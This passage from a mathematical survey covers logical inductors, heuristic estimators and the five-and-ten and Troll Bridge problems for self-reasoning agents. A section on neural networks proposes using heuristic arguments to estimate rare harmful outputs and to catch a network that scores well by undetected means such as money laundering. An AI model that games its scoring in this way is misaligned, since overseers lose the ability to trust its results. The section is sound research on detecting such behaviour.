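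An inductor based on Peano Arithmetic also learns to expect no contradiction of any specified length from stronger theories, such as standard set theory, if they are in fact consistent. When an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, the inductor learns to assign high probability to each one's inconsistency by the day it comes up, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long. So it does not simply assume that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction.

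By contrast, the price of the general statement "Peano Arithmetic is consistent" converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1, which is not guaranteed to be high. If the price went to 0, a trader with one dollar could collect unlimited shares by spending 50 cents on one when the price fell to 1/2, 25 cents on another when it fell to 1/4, and so on. Since Peano Arithmetic never refutes its own consistency, a world in which every share pays would always remain plausible, and the trader would exploit the prices. A similar trader keeps the price from going to 1.

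A computable method can't be expected to make the price approach 1 as the inductor sees more and more lengths without a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues report that Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no program can approximate a reasoner's final beliefs if those beliefs are at least weakly coherent, never become certain without proof, and always approach certainty in a general claim as they cover all its instances.

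Löb's theorem does not limit the prices, because it is about what a theory proves. Levine (2026) stresses in *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, that Peano Arithmetic itself has to prove the theorem's premise, and that it isn't enough for someone outside the theory to believe it. A high price doesn't make a sentence a theorem, so no price can meet this requirement.

Löb's argument fails if we replace "provable" with "the price today is above 0.99". If P is a contradiction, the diagonal sentence in the argument becomes equivalent to "today's price of this sentence is not above 0.99", and its price converges to 0.99. The argument needs the step from "the price is above 0.99" to "the price of *that* statement is above 0.99", but the introspection theorem doesn't guarantee this step when the price is so close to 0.99. The argument also needs closure under inference, which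 fails for any credences short of certainty.

Logical induction also bears on the proposal to hold soundness as a belief outside the theory. Critics of that proposal pointed out that an agent would then have to trust beliefs that, like its own, were held outside the theory, which brought the difficulty back. A logical inductor trusts its own later beliefs, including those that no proof supports. It can do so because its trust is a matter of degree and fails near paradoxical sentences.

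### Guarantees only in the long run

All of these theorems describe what happens as n grows. They give no useful limit on how long the inductor takes to learn a pattern, and they guarantee nothing about a particular sentence on a particular day. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so a program that outputs arbitrary prices for the first million days and follows the algorithm afterwards still meets the criterion.

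The algorithm also takes far too much computation to use in practice. To set a day's prices, it tries candidate lists of fractions one by one and checks each against every combination of true and false for the sentences the firm trades. For 100 sentences there are more than 10³⁰ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". An agent also can't direct the algorithm's effort to a particular question, such as whether a bridge will hold, when it needs an answer within the hour.

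The theorems show that a computable reasoner can trust its later beliefs without contradiction, which nobody had shown for an agent that relies on proof alone. They do not establish whether a practical heuristic reasoner has anything like this property, and the criterion gives no way to check for it on a finite record.

### From trusting beliefs to trusting actions

The Löbian obstacle arose for agents that decide whether to build a successor, and a logical inductor makes no decisions. Levine suggests one way to use its prices in decisions. A program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate has nothing to act on until it finds a proof. An agent that meets an unfamiliar program may need some degree of confidence before a proof is available, and the price of "the opponent cooperates" would provide it. But a good estimate of what another program will do isn't yet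 enough for an agent to decide whether to hand over its own future choices.

A limited result of this kind exists. Suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1 every day, and a computable function assigns a utility to each infinite sequence of choices. Choices in the distant future must make little difference to the utility, a restriction Fallenstein suggested to prevent endless procrastination. Each day the agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the utility of each option, assuming that it will make all later choices itself, and picks the option with the higher estimate. The traders receive a list of the agent's past choices. The proof rescales the utility each day because the difference between the two options would otherwise shrink to zero and make the result trivial.

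The agent's own future choices can also be compared with those of a rival program that would take over for the next c days. Under a further assumption described below, the agent comes to expect, in the long run, that the rival would do no better than the agent itself. For a single day, this follows almost immediately because the agent picks the option it rates higher. For a longer period, the proof uses the inductor's trust in its later expectations. Today's estimate equals the estimate the agent expects to make tomorrow, when it will again pick the option it rates higher, and the proof repeats this step to cover all c days.

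The conditions of the result show how far it is from solving the problem:

- **The rival has to be predictable.** An efficient program must be able to compute its choices in advance, so they can't depend on what it observes or on the agent's own prices. An agent that can judge only rivals it could simulate has avoided the hard part of approving a successor, which is to rely on one whose actions it can't foresee.
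- **The agent must judge untried behaviour well.** The extra assumption is that the expected utility of "whatever I choose" matches that of the specific choice the agent will make, even after up to c days of someone else's choices. An inductor learns from feedback, and an agent gets no feedback about actions it never takes. Rewriting its own code is usually such an action.
- **The environment must not punish the agent for being what it is.** Suppose the environment computes which choice the agent will make and penalizes that one. The agent then expects 0 from "whatever I choose" but 1/2 from each specific choice, and it has a reason to turn itself into something else.
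- **The period can't keep growing.** The agent needs trust in itself on every single day, and each of these estimates has its own error. If the period gets longer as time passes, new errors may come in faster than the old ones shrink. Someone may know that steady swimming would bring them to a distant island and still stay on the beach, because they doubt that they would keep swimming at every stage.

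An agent's expected later opinion is also not a good guide if the agent will have forgotten information it has now, as in the memory cases that critics raised against van Fraassen. In this set-up, the agent avoids the problem by keeping a full list of its past choices. If it remembers only its last few choices, the result covers only about as many days as it remembers.

The utility here also depends only on the agent's actions. The model therefore excludes other agents that predict the agent's choices and act on those predictions, as well as any environment that responds to the agent's reasoning rather than its actions. Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear whether logical inductors have sensible beliefs about what would happen if a fixed program chose something it provably doesn't choose. An agent that knows its own code needs such beliefs whenever it compares its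 options.

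## Heuristic arguments and estimators that cannot predict their own errors

A logical inductor learns from experience which mathematical patterns to trust. Mathematicians can often derive a good guess from the structure of the problem instead. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) call such a derivation a heuristic argument, and ask whether a program could evaluate one as mechanically as a proof checker evaluates a proof. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organization.

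A heuristic argument of this kind is mostly ordinary deduction, but where deduction can go no further, it uses a default guess called the presumption of independence. A reasoner who has estimates for the probabilities of A and B, but knows nothing about how they are related, multiplies the two to estimate the probability of both. The reasoner keeps this estimate until someone notices a connection. A proof has to rule out every possible connection, which makes proofs much harder to find.

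### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but a heuristic argument can estimate how many pairs start below 1,000,000.

By the prime number theorem, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, or about 1/13.8 when N is one million. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/13.8², or 1/191, so we would expect about 5,239 such pairs up to a million.

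The two events are related. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number of similar size. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. A random number has a 2/3 chance of not being divisible by 3, so if x and x + 2 were independent, the chance that neither is divisible by 3 would be 4/9. The actual chance is 1/3, because x must leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The same calculation gives a factor of 15/16 for divisibility by 5, and factors ever closer to 1 for larger primes. Together, these corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32.

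A smaller improvement is to give each number x its own probability of 1/ln x, because small numbers are prime more often than large ones.

| Estimate of twin prime pairs below 1,000,000 | Same probability for every number | Probability 1/ln x for each x |
|---|---|---|
| Independence alone | 5,239 | 6,247 |
| With the correction for small primes | 6,917 | 8,248 |

The true count is 8,169, so the best of these estimates is about 1% too high. According to the unproved Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, no further correction matters for very large N.

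### How a new consideration overturns an estimate

The same argument fails badly for pairs of primes that differ by 1. If we assume independence, we again expect 5,239 pairs below a million, and infinitely many overall with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probability of 1 accounted only for chance variation in where primes fall, and not for the possibility that we had overlooked a connection.

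Fermat's last theorem is a less obvious case. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. If we treat "x is a sum of two nth powers" and "x is an nth power" as independent, the probability of a solution for n = 4 is 2.8%. Checking small numbers and adding further corrections moves this figure to 2.3%, then 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%.

For n = 3, the heuristic argument gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, although solutions should be rare, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The explanation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

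Such reversals seem to be uncommon. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, but the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, though they are very rare. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution has d = 422,481.

### What a heuristic estimator should do

A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical efficient program that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set Π of heuristic arguments, and returns an estimate of Y, written G(Y | Π), or G(Y | π) for a single argument π. Like a proof checker, it doesn't search for arguments itself. A single proof settles a question, but one heuristic argument may support a high estimate and another a low one, so the estimator needs a set of them.

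Christiano and colleagues listed six desirable properties in 2022:

- **Constants.** The estimate of a number that is written out, such as 2, is that number.
- **Linearity.** G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π) for all numbers a and b.
- **Respect for proofs.** A proof that Y is at least 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
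- **Irrelevant arguments** make no difference.
- **Repeating or reordering** the arguments makes no difference.
- **Presumption of independence.** If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties. A simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best proved bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. The midpoint rule estimates each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) as 1/2. These estimates add up to 2, but the products add up to 1 because exactly one of them is 1, so the rule violates linearity. Another algorithm, which Neyman studied for logic circuits, satisfies linearity and respect for proofs, but uninformative arguments can change its estimates.

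An estimator can meet every requirement on the list even if some valid arguments make its estimates worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimator starts with an estimate of 0 for their sum. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. Someone who wants to mislead the estimator can choose such arguments, for instance by computing only the positive terms of a long sum. How an estimator should treat cherry-picked arguments is an open problem.

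The estimator is also meant to capture only part of what a heuristic reasoner does. Suppose a sum has 2²⁵⁶ terms, and 1,000 terms chosen at random are all 7. A heuristic reasoner would infer that the other terms are probably close to 7 too. The kind of estimator that most interests Christiano and colleagues would correct its estimates of those 1,000 terms but not of the others, because the sample does not explain why the others should be similar. A logical inductor, by contrast, could learn to trust arguments like the one above about the twin prime conjecture after many of them had predicted well, but it would not revise its credence in the conjecture on reading that argument.

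### Errors that the estimator cannot foresee

The six properties allow unreasonable estimators, so Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, looked for another requirement. Their principle of unpredictable errors is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could tell that its estimate was probably 3 too low, it should already have added 3. In its simplest form, the principle is

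G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0.

The error of the estimate is Y − G(Y | π), and the estimator's own estimate of that error must be 0.

For example, let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Before any calculation, each digit is treated as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so it has an expected value of 4.5 and the estimate of Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof π₁₀₁ that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. If the estimator, given π₁₀₁, estimated its own output at 89, then by linearity it would predict that its output was 1.5 too low. The formula rules this out by requiring it to estimate its own output at 90.5.

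**Iterated estimation** extends this to estimates that use more arguments. If Π′ is part of Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Let π₁₀₂ be a proof that the second digit is 4. With both proofs, the estimate is 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90. An estimator that has only π₁₀₁ should estimate that its estimate with both proofs will be 90.5, the same as its present estimate, because it has no reason to expect the second digit to be above or below average. A logical inductor's prices have a similar property in the long run.

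**Error orthogonality** also forbids errors that the estimator could predict from its other estimates. If Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π, then for all X and Y

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

Let X be the first digit, and suppose that an estimator given X adjusts its estimate of Y by too little, only half of X − 4.5. Before X is given, the expected error of the later estimate is 0, so this case doesn't violate iterated estimation. But the later estimate is predictably too low when X is high and too high when X is low. The expected product of the error and X is therefore 4.125 instead of 0, which violates error orthogonality.

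The restriction to parts of Π is necessary because someone with more information can often predict the error. Suppose the estimator has no arguments and therefore estimates Y at 90 and X at 4.5. An observer who has π₁₀₁ estimates Y at 90.5, and so expects the product of the error and the estimate of X to be 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25. The observer's ability to predict this doesn't count against the original estimate.

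A program could satisfy iterated estimation by recognizing the expression G(Y | Π) and returning G(Y | Π′), which would make it no better at estimating anything else. It is unclear whether this trick is compatible with respect for proofs. Both properties also give little help in designing an estimator, because even their simplest consequences refer to the estimator's own code, which the designer doesn't yet have.

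### Accuracy over many problems

The 2024 paper therefore examines an alternative called accuracy, which uses the actual average error over many similar problems instead of the estimator's own estimate of its error. Given a probability distribution over expressions Y, an estimate f(Y) is accurate with respect to a quantity X if the average of (Y − f(Y)) · X is 0. When X = 1, this means the errors average to 0. For other choices of X, it means that adding a multiple of X to the estimate would not reduce the average squared error.

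Suppose each expression has the form 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3c₂ ignores the first term, so its error is 2c₁. This error averages 0 and is uncorrelated with the estimate. But the product of this error and c₁ averages 2, so the estimate is not accurate with respect to c₁, and adding 2c₁ would improve it.

Christiano and colleagues tested accuracy on two problems that are hard to solve exactly. One is computing the average product of n random numbers that follow a joint normal distribution with mean 0. The answer is a sum over all ways of dividing the numbers into pairs. There are three ways to pair four numbers and more than 650 million ways to pair 20. A heuristic argument can add up some of these terms, and each partial sum is accurate by itself.

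The hard part is combining two partial sums. The natural method, linear regression, requires knowing how many terms they share, and counting the shared terms is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle with many interlocking conditions. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no efficient method combines partial sums with perfect accuracy. They found an efficient approximate method for partial sums that don't overlap too much, but left the general case open.

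The other problem is the permanent of a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Three independence assumptions give estimates of 10.5 from the row sums, 12 from the column sums and 12.5 from the sum of the whole table.

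Regression can combine these three estimates accurately, but it sometimes gives a negative result for a table with no negative entries, even though the permanent of such a table can't be negative. A more natural combination multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the estimate for the whole table, which in the example gives 10.5 × 12 / 12.5 = 10.08. This result is never negative for such tables, but it isn't accurate in the required sense.

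Accuracy also depends on an arbitrary choice of distribution, which Christiano and colleagues consider perhaps its greatest limitation. They rejected accuracy as a substitute for the two self-referential properties, and had no other formal version of the principle that they found satisfactory.

### Unpredictable error and soundness

A theory that asserts its own soundness schema is committed to the truth of whatever it proves, but an estimator can satisfy the principle of unpredictable errors without any commitment to its estimates being right. The condition G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0 means only that the estimator can't predict whether its estimate is too high or too low, and it puts no limit on the size of the error. Even a program that returns 0 for every expression satisfies iterated estimation and error orthogonality. It fails to meet all six properties on the list only because it gets written-out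 numbers wrong.

The condition also refers to particular arguments, whereas the schema refers to any proof that may exist. This difference matters even for ordinary proofs. Let V be a proof checker, x a statement and π a supposed proof of x. Christiano and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that the statement "if V accepts π as a proof of x, then x" always has a proof. If V accepts π, then π proves x and therefore the whole conditional. If V rejects π, a record of its run proves that V does not accept π, which makes the conditional true. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the statement is about one given π.

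Diagonal expressions can still cause trouble. The counterpart of the earlier sentence Q is an expression Y that equals 1 if G(Y | π) is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Let g stand for G(Y | π). Like a program's credence in Q, g is always wrong by at least 1/2. The principle permits a large error as long as the estimator can't foresee it from π, but it restricts what the estimator can think about g:

1. By iterated estimation, the estimate of Y − g is 0.
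2. By error orthogonality, the estimate of (Y − g) · g is also 0.
3. By linearity, the estimate of (Y − g)(g − 1/2) is therefore 0.
4. That product is 0 if g is exactly 1/2 and negative for every other g.

If the estimator treats its estimates as averages over the possible values of g, it must regard g as equal or immeasurably close to 1/2. It can't be certain that g is exactly 1/2, because Y would then be 0 and it could predict that its estimate was 1/2 too high. So it must leave open whether g is minutely below 1/2, as the reasoner in the 2013 scheme does with its credence in Q. If the estimator later receives a record of its own run as a further argument, it can correct its estimate of Y to 0, because Y depends only on the estimate it made from π.

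The 2022 paper applies diagonal sentences to a different question, whether arguments can lead the estimator to the truth. One might want every true sentence to have a set of arguments that raises its estimated probability to 1, or as close as one likes, and keeps it there whatever further arguments are added. Let D be equivalent to "no arguments settle D at 1 in this way". If some arguments did settle D at 1, D would be false and its negation true. Other arguments would then have to settle the negation at 1, which is impossible because the two estimates must add up to 1. So no arguments settle D at 1, which makes D a true sentence without the desired property.

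A weaker requirement is that arguments should never permanently reduce the probability of a true sentence to 0. Christiano and colleagues knew of no diagonal sentence that makes this impossible. For some sentences, they expected the estimate to swing up and down forever, because each argument that raises it can be answered by pointing out how high it has become. But an estimator can meet this requirement trivially, for example by always deferring to the longest argument. Nobody has shown that a *reasonable* estimator would avoid diagonal problems, and in 2024 Christiano and colleagues still wrote of a good estimator "if one exists".

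### Proposed uses on neural networks

The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* on the 2024 paper gives neural networks as the main reason for this research. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so an estimator could estimate its average error or its chance of producing a harmful output. Proofs about large networks may be too long to find, and testing can miss rare events. If a network misbehaves on one input in a billion, testers need about a billion random inputs to see it happen once. A heuristic argument based on the network's internal structure might provide an estimate of that probability even if testers have never seen the network misbehave.

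Another proposal is to detect when a network does well for an unusual reason. Suppose a network manages money, and a set of arguments Π explains that it scores well on its training data because it makes good investments. On a new input it again scores well, but an estimate based on Π predicts a poor score. The network must then have succeeded in some other way, perhaps through money laundering that the scoring system didn't detect.

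These proposals are sketches, and they need both an estimator and a way to find the arguments. People could hardly write such arguments by hand for a large network, so Christiano and colleagues hope to train them alongside the network. By October 2024 they had turned to a related approach that models the statistical distribution of the network's internal activity, layer by layer. Simple bell-curve models cannot explain everything a network may do, so the approach still needed a richer class of models. It also needed a training objective that would favour models that explain the behaviour in question.

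## When beliefs about one's own choice decide the choice

An agent that compares its options has to work out what would follow from each one, including those it will not take. If it knows its own code, it may be able to deduce which option it will choose, and it then has to work out what would follow from choices it knows to be impossible. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show that this can go badly wrong even in a very easy decision, the five-and-ten problem.

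### Five dollars or ten

An agent may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Let A be the bill it takes and U the amount it receives. The world is a short program that returns 10 if A = 10 and 5 if A = 5. The agent can read this program as well as its own code. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

"if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y",

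where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

One would expect the agent to find no such proof and take the ten. But let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". In logic, an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. So if the agent takes the five, both parts of P are true, the second one only because A = 10 is false. If the agent takes the ten, P is false, because U is then 10. P is therefore equivalent to "the agent takes the five", and the agent's theory can prove this equivalence. The rest follows from Löb's theorem:

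1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof with x greater than y, so it takes the five.
3. So P is true.
4. The theory can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P.

The agent finds what Demski and Garrabrant call a spurious proof and takes the five. The proof contains no logical error, but it assigns the ten a value of 0 only because the agent doesn't take it. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the agent's rule to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5", which no longer mentions which bill is worth more.

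*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument confuses P being provable with the agent's search finding a proof of P. An agent that stops after a fixed time could miss a proof that exists. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem answers this objection for an agent that checks every proof of up to k characters. Whatever k is, a proof of P within the limit would make the agent take the five, which is the premise of the bounded theorem. The agent therefore takes the five for every large enough k. If k is too small for any proof, it takes the ten, so a longer search makes its choice worse.

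The agent's design is lopsided, since a proof can only ever make it take the five. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that accepts any proof about what the two actions lead to and takes the action that is better according to that proof. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it searches the shortest proofs first, it should do well here, because a genuine proof only has to follow a very short program. In a complicated world the genuine proof gets longer, while a spurious proof can skip the consequences of the action that the agent doesn't take.

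Probabilities alone don't remove the difficulty. A common way to evaluate an action is to calculate the expected utility given that one takes it. The probability of getting $10 given that A = 10 is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability that A = 10. If the agent is certain that it will take the five, this is 0/0, which is undefined.

A logical inductor need not be certain of its choice, but *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a related failure. A trader can lower the agent's estimate of an option by betting that it would turn out badly. If the agent then avoids the option, no outcome can settle the bet against the trader, who loses no money and can do the same in the next round.

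### Repairs and what they cost

The best-known repair is the chicken rule, which requires the agent to immediately take any action it proves it won't take. If the agent proved that A is not 10, it would take the ten. Its theory could also prove this, by simulating the agent's computation, and would therefore be inconsistent. So a consistent theory contains no proof that A is not 10, and no proof of P either, since P implies that the agent takes the five. The drawback is that the agent can never deduce its own choice. If its theory is inconsistent after all, it may also take a terrible action merely because it has proved that it won't.

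*Two Major Obstacles* treats random exploration as the equivalent for agents that learn. The agent takes every possible action with some small probability. When it evaluates an action it normally avoids, it can draw on what happened when simpler, earlier versions of itself tried that action at random. A random action does little harm when the agent is choosing between banknotes, but it can be disastrous near a cliff. The same action may also have different consequences when the agent takes it on purpose than when it takes it at random.

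*a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes giving the agent an explicit description of what would happen under each action, instead of deriving an action's value from proofs about what the agent does. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent could replace A with 10 in the world's program and read off the result. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests that the agent reason about a similar agent instead of itself, with a counter of past decisions to tell the two apart.

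Both proposals separate the agent that chooses from the agent it reasons about. This is harmless when the only result of the choice is that the agent receives a banknote. But if the world also contains a copy of the agent, or a program that reads its code, we need a rule for what else changes when the agent's action changes, and neither proposal provides one.

### Troll Bridge with proofs

The chicken rule has its own weakness, which Abram Demski explains in *Troll Bridge*, crediting the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth +10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0. The troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10, if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the first version, the agent reasons in Peano Arithmetic, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent.

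The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest utility. Since not crossing provably gives 0, the agent crosses if Peano Arithmetic proves "if I cross, the utility is +10", and otherwise it doesn't. This rule includes the chicken rule, because a proof that the agent won't cross would make it cross. Such a proof would also establish that crossing gives +10, since a false statement implies anything.

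Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10". Peano Arithmetic can reason as follows:

1. Suppose B is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By the agent's rule, "if the agent crosses, the utility is +10" is provable too.
4. The utility can't be both −10 and +10, so from lines 1 and 3 it is provable that the agent doesn't cross.
5. The agent crosses because a certain proof exists. Peano Arithmetic can confirm the existence of any proof that exists, so it is also provable that the agent crosses.
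6. From lines 4 and 5, Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent.
7. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
8. Lines 2 to 7 show that if the agent crosses, the utility is −10. That is B, and it depends only on the assumption in line 1. So Peano Arithmetic proves □B → B.
9. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves B.

The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to disaster and goes through the stream. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the troll would not have blown up the bridge.

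Demski considers it reasonable for a proof-based agent to stay off the bridge, because the bridge is safe only if the agent's logic is consistent, which the agent can't know. But he objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, when it should be unsure. The agent also reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing.

One commenter found the reasoning sane, arguing that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That amounts to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. Demski replied with the example of a chess player who sees that giving up her queen forces checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players give up their queen and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, so she should keep hers. But her only evidence that she is a poor player is the move she is evaluating.

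When the commenter pressed Demski on the example, he conceded part of it. If a move looks bad for some independent reason, the player can fairly infer from it that they are playing badly today. The inference is circular only if the move looks bad *because* of the mistakes the player expects to make after it. Demski allowed that the proof-based agent might be closer to the sane case, since it can't prove the bridge safe and so has an independent reason not to cross. An agent that can take a calculated risk doesn't have that reason.

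Another reader pointed out that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as what the agent does when it finds no suitable proof. Demski replied that one can adapt the troll to each modified agent, and that it would be worrying enough if an agent's sanity depended on its default action.

### Troll Bridge with probabilities

The second version replaces proofs of utility with expected utility. The agent has a credence for every sentence and follows three rules in order:

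- If its credence that it will cross is 0, it crosses.
- If its credence that it won't cross is 0, it doesn't cross.
- Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected utility given that it takes that action. In a tie, it doesn't cross.

The first two rules are a chicken rule for credences, and they also prevent the division by zero. If the agent crosses because of the first rule, the troll blows up the bridge.

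Demski assumes that the agent gives credence 0 to anything its theory can refute and credence 1 to anything its theory can prove. The argument also needs the theory to prove this about the agent. Let B again be "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10", and suppose that B is provable and that the agent crosses. The agent is certain of B, so whenever its credence in crossing is above 0, its expected utility given that it crosses is −10. It would not have crossed under the third rule, so it must have crossed under the first. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10. The theory has again proved □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B.

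This time the decision is plainly a mistake. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that its logic is in order and that the bridge would hold. We would expect it to value crossing at about 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, but it values crossing at −10. Because the agent is certain of B, all of its credence in crossing goes to cases in which the bridge blows up. Dividing by that credence gives −10 however small the credence is, and the 99% never enters the calculation. If the explosion were worth −0.000001 instead of −10, the agent would still give up the +10 to avoid it.

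Critics reject the assumption that the agent is certain of everything provable, because a real reasoner has found only finitely many proofs. Löb's theorem concerns provability in a theory that contains arithmetic and all its consequences, and a finite stock of proofs is not such a theory. Demski replies that the agent only has to respect the proofs it can see and eventually find the Löbian proof. In his account, a logical inductor that explores at random may cross many times, collect +10 each time and apparently learn that the bridge is safe, but it stops crossing when it finds that proof.

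He leaves out the proof for that case. Critch's bounded theorem shows that limiting proof length doesn't by itself prevent such arguments. But the theorem requires that, for every limit k, a proof of B within that limit makes B true, so the agent must reliably act on such a proof. A logical inductor's guarantees hold only in the long run and don't constrain its prices on a particular day. The argument is therefore solid for an agent that is certain of every theorem. For one that learns theorems gradually, the argument is plausible, but his post doesn't establish it.

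Other critics reject the way the agent evaluates its options. One commenter thought the agent's conclusion would be right for an onlooker who knows its code and sees it step onto the bridge. The onlooker should infer that the agent's reasoning had gone wrong and expect an explosion. But in the commenter's view, the agent itself should consider only what its crossing would cause when it decides.

This is a version of an old dispute about evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend not smoking, although abstaining can't remove the lesion. Demski came to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion", with a flaw in the agent's logic in place of the lesion.

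Defenders of evidential decision theory answer the original case with the "tickle defence". As Casper (2020) describes it in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, the agent can already feel an urge to smoke. It learns all it can about the lesion from that urge, so smoking adds no bad news. Casper finds that this defence fails if the correlation is perfect, for instance if an all-knowing predictor has announced that the agent either has the lesion and will smoke, or doesn't have it and won't smoke. Troll Bridge seems to be such a case, because the agent has proved that crossing implies an explosion. Demski, who has defended evidential decision theory elsewhere, writes that his defences work for the chess example but not for Troll Bridge.

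Another objection is that the troll is unfair. One commenter showed that if a "dumb reason" includes crossing despite a proof that crossing is bad, a similar argument defeats agents with almost any way of evaluating actions. Demski agreed that such a definition begs the question. He thought one should test each decision theory with a troll whose definition of a dumb reason is acceptable to that theory's supporters. The commenter said he would cross the bridge. He would tell himself that he is usually reasonable, expect to be fine, and stop thinking before he found the proof.

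Forcing the agent to explore doesn't help, because crossing at random also counts as crossing for a dumb reason. Demski connects forced exploration to the chicken rule through an intermediate rule, "if your credence that you will take an action is below some small number, take it". This extends the chicken rule from impossible actions to unlikely ones, and it makes the agent's behaviour hard for the agent to predict, much as a random choice does. When the troll punishes exploration too, a learning agent that respects proofs also refuses to cross.

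An agent that learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning may never learn to cross if the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent explores. But if it starts out expecting enough from crossing, it crosses on purpose from the first day and does well. Whether it refuses depends on its initial expectations and its experience, whereas the agents above reach certainty whatever they believed at first. So probabilities alone don't protect an agent that also trusts proofs about itself and treats its own action as evidence. But without the chicken rule, such an agent is open to the more common spurious proofs, and Demski offers no solution that avoids both problems.

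### Cooperation from the same theorem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent takes an action because it can prove that it will. The same mechanism makes Critch's two programs, which read each other's code, cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his version of the game, both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different program. But if one player adds a comment to the code, both programs defect. Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) instead studied agents that base their decisions on proofs about each other's behaviour. Like Critch's programs, their FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will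 cooperate, but FairBot has no limit on proof length.

The ordinary form of Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other. No opponent can exploit FairBot if its theory is sound, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will cooperate too.

No computer could run the 2014 agents, since their proofs could have any length. To extend the result to programs limited to proofs of at most k characters, Critch had to account for the length of every step in the proof of Löb's theorem. Combining a proof of "if p, then q" with a proof of p gives a proof of q that is as long as the two together, plus a constant. A proof that a given proof exists is longer than the given proof, but with a good encoding its length should grow only in proportion to the length of the given proof.

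A single general proof of fixed length covers every large k. To apply it to a particular k, the program only has to write that number into the proof. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, writing it takes 333 binary digits, while the program may use 10¹⁰⁰ characters. The proof is therefore much shorter than the limit when k is large.

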